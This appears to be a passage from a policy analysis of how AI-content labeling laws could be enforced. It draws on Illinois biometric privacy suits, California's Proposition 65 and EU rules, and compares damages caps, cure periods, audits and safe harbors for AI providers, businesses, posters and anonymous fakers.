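People came to accept email filters partly because their mistakes do little harm. A wrongly filtered coupon sits in a junk folder, where the recipient can find it. Deleting a genuine video of police violence because software misclassified it as AI-generated would be much worse. Even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a large platform. If users post 100 million genuine items a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them (invented figures), it mislabels 100,000 items a day, too many for any court to hear appeals.

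Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or demotes a post must give the user its reasons and a way to complain, and the user can take the dispute to an independent body. People who send email to Gmail users have no equivalent protections. The Act would help a photographer whose picture a platform hides because it suspects it was made with AI, but it would help less if the platform only added a mistaken label.

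Private enforcement also gives companies power that voters do not control. Google changed how businesses around the world send mail by announcing new conditions for delivery, without a vote by any legislature or the public. Those conditions covered sender authentication and spam, which has few defenders. A company that judges whether political videos are authentic has much more influence over public debate. American law largely protects that influence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's choices about which posts to show in its main feed are protected speech.

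In China, the danger comes from platforms acting for the state. The regulator's notice on short videos lists accounts it had silenced or closed for posting invented stories without the required label. The stories included staged quarrels between wives and mothers-in-law and a fictional driver who rescues stranded newlyweds. The regulator objected that some had stirred up social anxiety or won public favor with fake good deeds. Officials can use a labeling rule this broad to punish stories they dislike, and users who lose their accounts cannot easily tell whether the cause was the missing label or the story itself.

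### Popular fakes and private channels

Spam hurts Gmail because users complain about it and may leave. But an entertaining AI video can make money for a platform by keeping people watching ads, and if a label makes the video less appealing, the platform earns less. That may help explain why some companies failed to label content from their own generators, though technical problems were also part of the reason.

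Platforms can also have an incentive to encourage AI content. MIDiA Research's *Seems like AI slop* describes how LinkedIn's own writing assistant encouraged a flood of similar posts, which reduced trust in a site that people use for business. LinkedIn has since removed the assistant. LinkedIn also tied with Pinterest for the best result in Indicator's second test, so the comparison shows little about why LinkedIn did well.

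Platforms could improve their labeling by starting with a small group of accounts. AI Forensics found that accounts specializing in automated AI posts produced more than 80% of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results. A platform could label such an account once instead of judging each of its videos, much as email providers judge a sender by its past mail.

Platforms cannot label content that they never handle. A platform with a good enough detector might still catch a fake made with an open model if it appears in a public feed. But it cannot catch a cloned voice on a phone call or a fake document on the faker's own website. Messaging services also cannot check end-to-end encrypted messages, because they cannot read them.

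## Which enforcement designs would suit AI labeling laws?

A penalty that deters a shop with an undisclosed chatbot will not deter an anonymous account that posts fake videos, so an AI labeling law needs more than one method of enforcement. Older disclosure laws use most of the available methods. Illinois lets people sue companies that scan their fingerprints or faces without notice and consent. California lets private groups sue over missing warnings about toxic chemicals once they have notified officials. Both laws have led to a great many claims, and both states have since tried to fix the side effects.

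### Illinois pays by the scan, then by the person

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act, or BIPA, in 2008. Before a private company collects a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, it must tell them what it is collecting and why, and get their written consent. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees.

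Plaintiffs filed only about two suits a year under Illinois's biometric privacy law through 2016, according to *DMCAR Trend #4* by Maatman and Riley (2026), defense lawyers who regard most of this litigation as a business model. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue the amusement park company Six Flags over her 14-year-old son's fingerprint without showing that the scan had harmed him. Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, counted 12 federal suits in 2018 and 173 in 2020. Washington's email law also went largely unused for years, until one ruling made claims easy to prove.

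The sums then grew quickly. In October 2022 a jury ordered the railway BNSF to pay $228 million, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 people who had registered their fingerprints at its facilities. The judge later vacated the award, and BNSF settled for $75 million. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle's workers scanned their fingers to open pay stubs and computers, and a class of 9,500 could have claimed about $17 billion. The court added that judges could award less than the full amount. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery, however many times a company collects the same identifier by the same method.

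| Year | BIPA suits (Maatman and Riley) | How courts counted violations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 362 | Unsettled |
| 2023 | 417 | By the scan, from February |
| 2024 | 427 | By the person, from August |
| 2025 | 150 | By the person, though courts disagreed about older scans |

Filings fell 65% in 2025. Settlements fell less, from more than $206 million to $136.6 million, as Legal Newsline (2026) reports.

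The limit probably caused much of the drop, but Maatman and Riley, lawyers consulted for Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025), think plaintiffs' firms also moved on to more lucrative laws. The main one is a California wiretapping law from 1967 that pays $5,000 per violation, which plaintiffs now apply to the tracking code on ordinary websites. The timing of court rulings also suggests that the limit was not the only cause. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs in on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* (2026) describes a growing consensus among trial judges that the limit did not cover earlier violations. The federal appeals court rejected that view only on April 1, 2026 (Illinois State Bar Association, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, 2026). During much of 2025, plaintiffs with old scans could still hope to be paid for each one,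 yet they filed far fewer suits.

Most defendants were employers. Workers brought 58% of the 909 federal cases that Fensom and colleagues examined, and most of those cases involved fingerprints. A technology industry group traced 88% of 677 state and federal filings to workplace timekeeping, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Illinois Biometric Privacy Suits Hit Employers, Study Finds* (2023). Employers are easy to sue because their payroll records list everyone they scanned. A chatbot operator's logs could also identify the people affected, but a website that publishes an unlabeled picture may not know who saw it.

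The Institute for Legal Reform (2024), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, points out that Illinois, Texas and Washington have similar biometric laws, but only Illinois allows private suits. Illinois plaintiffs had filed more than 200 suits in two years when Biometric Update's *Kronos wins reduction of biometric data privacy suit scope* (2019) remarked that attorneys general in states that don't allow private suits seemed less inclined to act.

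None of these counts measures how many companies now ask for consent. Still, supporters of BIPA have a good argument for heavy damages. OnLabor's *The Biometric Information Privacy Act* stresses that the legislature aimed to protect biometric data before anyone compromises it, and nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint. A missing AI label seldom does permanent harm, which is a reason to set damages for it much lower than $1,000.

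### California's warnings on washing machines

Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 listed chemicals. Before suing, a private enforcer must send the company, the attorney general and the local prosecutor a notice with facts to support the claim. The California Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026), an analysis of a reform bill, explains that the enforcer can sue after 60 days if no prosecutor has taken the case. Penalties run up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and the National Law Review notes that winners also recover their legal fees.

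Notice to officials has not kept the number of private claims down. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) counts more than 2,600 notices that private enforcers had already sent that year. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Proposition 65* (2025) uses the attorney general's data to report more than 890 settlements worth over $26 million in 2022 and more than 1,300 worth over $101 million in 2024. The average settlement therefore rose from about $30,000 to about $78,000. Food, personal care and clothing companies receive most of the notices.

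Officials can see every claim but have trouble stopping a bad settlement. In 2024 the attorney general objected to a deal that let the seafood company Bumble Bee increase customers' exposure to mercury without warning them, but the court approved the deal. The attorney general had more success against a firm whose lawyers had sent over 300 similar notices about lead and collected at least $7,079,750 in fees and costs. The judge agreed that the lawyers had not justified their settlement, according to LexBlog. The 2026 bill, which the attorney general sponsored, would require a settlement over a missing warning to reduce the exposure or supply the warning. An AI labeling law that allows private suits should require settlements to correct the violation from the start, since many ADA settlements have also left the original fault in place.

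The suits also led companies to post warnings that nobody needed. State regulations offer optional "safe harbor" wording that businesses can use to satisfy the law, and from 2018 this included a short version that named no chemical. OEHHA, the state agency that runs the program, reported in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) that it had found the short version on washing machines, refrigerators and stoves. Some of these warnings concerned chemicals sealed inside a motor, where no customer would touch them. An employee of a pet bed company told one customer that the company had to put the warning on everything.

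California's Proposition 65 makes the defendant prove that no warning is required, which usually takes expert witnesses. Arnold & Porter's *Proposition 65 Recent Chemical Listings* (2017) explains that businesses often choose to warn instead. In December 2024 the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment began requiring the short version of the warning to name at least one chemical, expecting that companies would then check whether they had anything to warn about. Environmental and health groups had pressed for the change, according to the Center for Environmental Health's *California Health Agency Improves Short Form Prop 65 Warnings*. Businesses have three years to switch, so the result is not yet known.

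Proposition 65 has better evidence of changing companies' behavior than most laws that rely on private suits. Researchers interviewed representatives of 32 large manufacturers and retailers, and 78% reported reformulating products because of the law, according to Food Packaging Forum's *California’s Proposition 65 influences industry decision making, research shows*. In 41% of the interviews, companies had removed the listed chemical. Companies consistently preferred this to posting a warning, according to one of the researchers in Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law*. This evidence comes from companies' own accounts, and Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* discloses that settlement money from Proposition 65 cases helped pay for a related study. That study found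 that levels of some chemicals in people's bodies fell after listing, but they fell across the whole country, so other causes may have contributed.

A company could similarly avoid an AI label by no longer using AI pictures, or by having an editor review its AI-written articles. Removing a toxic chemical is a success, but legislators who only want readers to know what they are looking at may not care whether a magazine goes back to stock photographs.

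### What one missing label costs

Suppose a website omits a required label for 30 days. (All figures in this example are invented.) Officials who can fine it $5,000 a day could seek $150,000. If the chance that they act is 0.2%, the expected fine is $300. For a site that saves $5,000 by omitting the label, complying would be cheaper only if that chance exceeded 3.3%, about 17 times as high.

Now suppose that each visitor can claim $1,000. Claims over the same omission would total $20 million. If each person visited three times and a court counted each visit, as the Illinois court counted each scan, the total would be $60 million. A rule like the 2024 amendment would reduce that to $20 million, which could still bankrupt most websites.

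| Rule | Officials' claim | Expected cost at a 0.2% chance | Visitors' claim | Expected cost at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $150,000 | $300 | $20 million | $400,000 |
| Total capped at $500,000 | $150,000 | $300 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Total capped at $50,000 | $50,000 | $100 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Cure period, label added in time | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The higher cap, $500,000, does not affect the officials' case, and it keeps the private one from ruining the defendant. A lawyer who takes a quarter of $500,000 receives $125,000 and will still file. A quarter of $50,000 is $12,500, which may not cover the work of a class action, so the lower cap would end most private suits even though the right to sue would remain. A fixed cap also means that a site with two million visitors can owe no more than one with 20,000. Linking the cap to turnover, as the EU's AI Act does for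 fines, avoids that problem.

Caps can also change whom lawyers sue and what payments they seek. Sidley's *Biometric Litigation Risks Endure Even Post BIPA Amendment* (2024) predicted that Illinois's limit might lead plaintiffs toward companies with more people in their records, since damages per person were now lower. When California capped one kind of payment in Proposition 65 settlements, industry representatives predicted in Citeline's *Prop 65 Private-Enforcement Reforms Won’t Disincentivize Bounty Hunting* that lawyers would ask for higher fees or penalties instead. A cap works best if it covers everything the defendant pays, including fees.

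### Free warnings and paid ones

A cure period reduces both claims to zero if the site adds the label in time. The site then has no financial reason to add the label before it receives a warning, even if someone is certain to notice that it is missing. Private enforcers would earn nothing by sending a warning, so few would send one.

The Institute for Legal Reform argues for cure periods by pointing to BIPA, which has none. It says the law is so complex that a small business can face millions of dollars in liability over a technical mistake. That is a fair criticism of a law with no cap on damages. But the evidence on how well warnings work is limited, and the best comes from the privacy group noyb's campaign on cookie banners. Companies that received its letters fixed 42% of the violations, but about 82% of the companies still had not fully complied, and noyb filed 422 formal complaints.

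A better design would attach a small fee to the warning. For example, the first person to report a violation could collect $300 from the site, which would owe nothing more if it added the label within 14 days. If one offender in five receives such a report, the expected cost is $60, which is enough to encourage compliance when the duty takes one line of text. The danger is a flood of demand letters like those German website owners received over Google Fonts. To prevent this, the law could allow only one fee per violation and require the reporter to file evidence with an official registry, much as Proposition 65 enforcers must already notify the attorney general. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

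### Paying officials to look

In the example, funding for officials matters because it raises the 0.2%. None of the laws compared here offers a clean test of the effect of dedicated funding, and the GDPR's record is mixed. National regulators' combined budgets doubled in six years, but large cases stayed slow. Ireland's regulator still has only about €1,800 for each new case.

Letting an agency keep its fines would be a mistake because officials, like bounty hunters, would have a reason to favor profitable cases over cases involving more harm. Recovering investigation costs from offenders is safer, and the AI Office and California's public lawyers can already do so. But this covers only the cases they win, so legislators would also have to fund routine testing. An annual fee on large AI providers could pay for it, though the companies will object to paying for their own inspection.

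Officials can also use one settlement to reach other companies. In a California case over cadmium and lead in seafood, the attorney general gave other companies until March 23, 2026 to ask to join the settlement, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026). Those that joined would have to negotiate a payment and accept the terms. An attorney general who settled with one chatbot operator over missing notices could make the same offer to the rest of the industry, which would cost much less than suing each company.

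Audits and reporting duties help regulators check things that outsiders cannot see, such as whether an editor reviewed an article or how often a watermark survives translation. They produce few lawsuits, and an auditor can criticize a needless label as easily as a missing one. California has tried a modest version of this approach. Between 2019 and March 2023, OEHHA sent 40 letters asking businesses to explain their Proposition 65 warnings, 33 of them to businesses that used the short form. Most businesses did not identify an exposure that was likely to need a warning, so a few letters were enough to expose the problem of needless warnings. Some businesses never answered, which suggests that a reporting duty needs its own penalty.

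### Safe harbors that reward checking

A safe harbor reduces suits against businesses that follow an approved method and leaves others exposed. Its effect on labels depends on what a business must do to qualify. California protected companies that printed a sentence, and many printed it without checking anything.

The AI equivalent is a notice in the footer of every page stating that the site may contain AI-generated content. Suppose a site has 1,000 photographs, of which 50 are AI-generated, and checking each one costs $5. Checking them all costs $5,000. The footer costs nothing and is true, but readers can't tell from it which photographs are AI-generated. A safe harbor should therefore require labels on individual items and records of how the business decided which items needed one. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to this model because signatories commit to specific marking and labeling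 measures.

Vague warnings are also easier to attack under the First Amendment. In 2025 a federal court barred Proposition 65 warnings about acrylamide in food because scientists dispute the risk of eating this substance, which forms during cooking. California appealed, according to the National Law Review's *Your Proposition 65 2025 “Wrapped”* (2026). In June 2026 the attorney general conceded that cancer warnings for diethanolamine, a cosmetics ingredient, were also unconstitutional, Greenberg Traurig reports. Labeling a particular picture as AI-generated does not raise that kind of scientific dispute.

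| Design | Number of suits | Who gets sued | Compliance | Needless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed damages for each person | Hundreds a year in Illinois | Known companies with records of who was affected | Not measured | Likely where a business is unsure whether AI was used |
| Private suits after notice | Thousands of notices a year in California | Sellers of common consumer goods | Many large companies changed their products | Widespread |
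| Cure period | Few | Those who ignore a warning | Mostly after a warning | Little pressure to add them |
| Cap on damages | Fewer as the cap falls | Depends on whether the cap is per person or in total | Weaker if the cap is very low | Less pressure to add them |
| Funded public enforcement | Few | Large or harmful violators | Depends on the odds of a case | Few, since officials can ignore trivial faults |
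| Audits and reports | Very few | Companies already under supervision | Best for hidden duties | An auditor can object to them |
| Safe harbor | Fewer against those who use it | Those outside it | Better if the standard is clear | Many, if a general notice is enough |

### Large AI providers

Public testing, audits and fines linked to turnover suit the companies that run the big generators, because there are few of them and officials can easily test what they produce. A clear technical standard gives these companies a definite requirement to meet. Per-person damages would be absurdly large here. A company whose generator failed to mark a million pictures would owe $1 billion at $1,000 each, though hardly any viewer could show a loss.

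Consumer advocates have the strongest argument against relying on a single regulator, because Ireland's record under the GDPR shows how long everyone waits when one office falls behind. The solution is to let others bring cases too, without paying them for each unlabeled image. California does this with its counties and cities, and the EU does it with approved consumer organizations.

Providers will argue, reasonably, that audits will punish them for marks that other people remove and that a fixed standard will soon be out of date. Auditors should test files as they leave the generator and after ordinary editing, and should not count deliberate removal against the provider. Regulators also worry that testing watermarks may take staff away from supervising more dangerous uses of AI. Charging providers for routine tests would let regulators hire separate staff to run them.

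### Businesses with chatbots

Officials can't check every ordinary business, but customers can easily spot a missing notice. Private claims suit these businesses if each claim starts with a warning and is for a small sum. A business knows whether it uses a bot, so it has little reason to label everything as a precaution, and compliance costs almost nothing.

Suppose the shop whose site gets 20,000 visitors a month, or about 667 a day, is missing a chatbot notice. A customer reports it on day 10, and the shop has until day 24 to add it. If the shop does so, it pays only the $300 reporting fee. If it does nothing, it owes $25 to each person who visits after the deadline. After six days and 4,000 visitors, it would owe $100,000. A cap would limit the total for larger sites. A lawyer would take that case, which the owner could have avoided by adding a one-sentence notice before the deadline.

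Any payment to private enforcers attracts people who look for faults to make money, as industry groups would point out. The safeguards described above would reduce this problem but not remove it, though the sums would be too small to frighten an innocent business into settling. Consumer advocates would object that the first violation is nearly free and that a company could run hidden bots until someone complained. The grace period should therefore apply only once, and a company that later removes its notice should owe damages from the first day.

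Regulators have reason to distrust private settlements, given the California attorney general's experience with Proposition 65. A law could require the parties to file every settlement, and could void any settlement if the site hasn't posted the required notice. This would add paperwork to each case, but that is better than discovering years later that lawyers had collected fees from sites that never added the notice.

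Phone calls need a different approach because a caller cannot prove that the voice was artificial. Officials who can demand call records are better placed to handle these cases.

### People who post

An individual who forgets to label an AI picture should face a correction on the platform, not a fine or lawsuit. Public enforcement would have a tiny expected cost for that person, while private damages would be far out of proportion. If each viewer could claim $1,000, someone whose unlabeled video of a talking cat reached 50,000 viewers would owe $50 million. The EU's AI Act already leaves private posters out of its labeling duty. Platforms can ask uploaders to declare AI content and can add a missing label in seconds, as usually happened in the Chinese campaign against unlabeled short videos.

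Some of the cruelest fakes come from individuals, and consumer advocates can fairly say that a correction is a poor remedy for a faked nude picture of a classmate. Laws against such pictures, like the EU's ban on making intimate images without consent, suit those cases better than any labeling rule.

Platforms would bear the cost and the blame for mistakes. A photographer whose genuine picture receives an AI label needs a quick way to appeal to a person, and platforms will say that reviewing appeals is expensive. Regulators cannot judge the system from outside, so they would need regular reports on how many labels a platform added, how many it withdrew after an appeal, and how often it missed test files that officials had uploaded.

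### Anonymous deceivers

Penalties for missing labels hardly matter to people who hide their identity and set out to deceive. If the chance of finding them is one in 10,000, a $20 million claim has an expected cost of $2,000, and many could not pay the claim even if caught. Enforcement money for this group should go to tracing and international cooperation, and prosecutors should rely mainly on laws against fraud, impersonation and election interference. Platforms can limit the damage in the meantime by removing accounts.

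The best argument for keeping the label duty here is that it can help prosecutors. Fraud requires proof of intent and often of a victim's loss, while proving that a label is missing may take only the file and the generator's records. Once investigators have a name, the extra charge can help secure a settlement. The FTC's answer about spam still applies, however, because identifying the violator is harder than proving the violation.

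Tracing a file to the person who requested it depends on AI providers keeping records. AI companies can object, and privacy advocates would agree, that this means storing the requests of millions of innocent users. A legislature could limit the intrusion by setting a short retention period and requiring a court order before officials see a user's name. The records would not help trace files made with a free model that runs on the faker's own computer.
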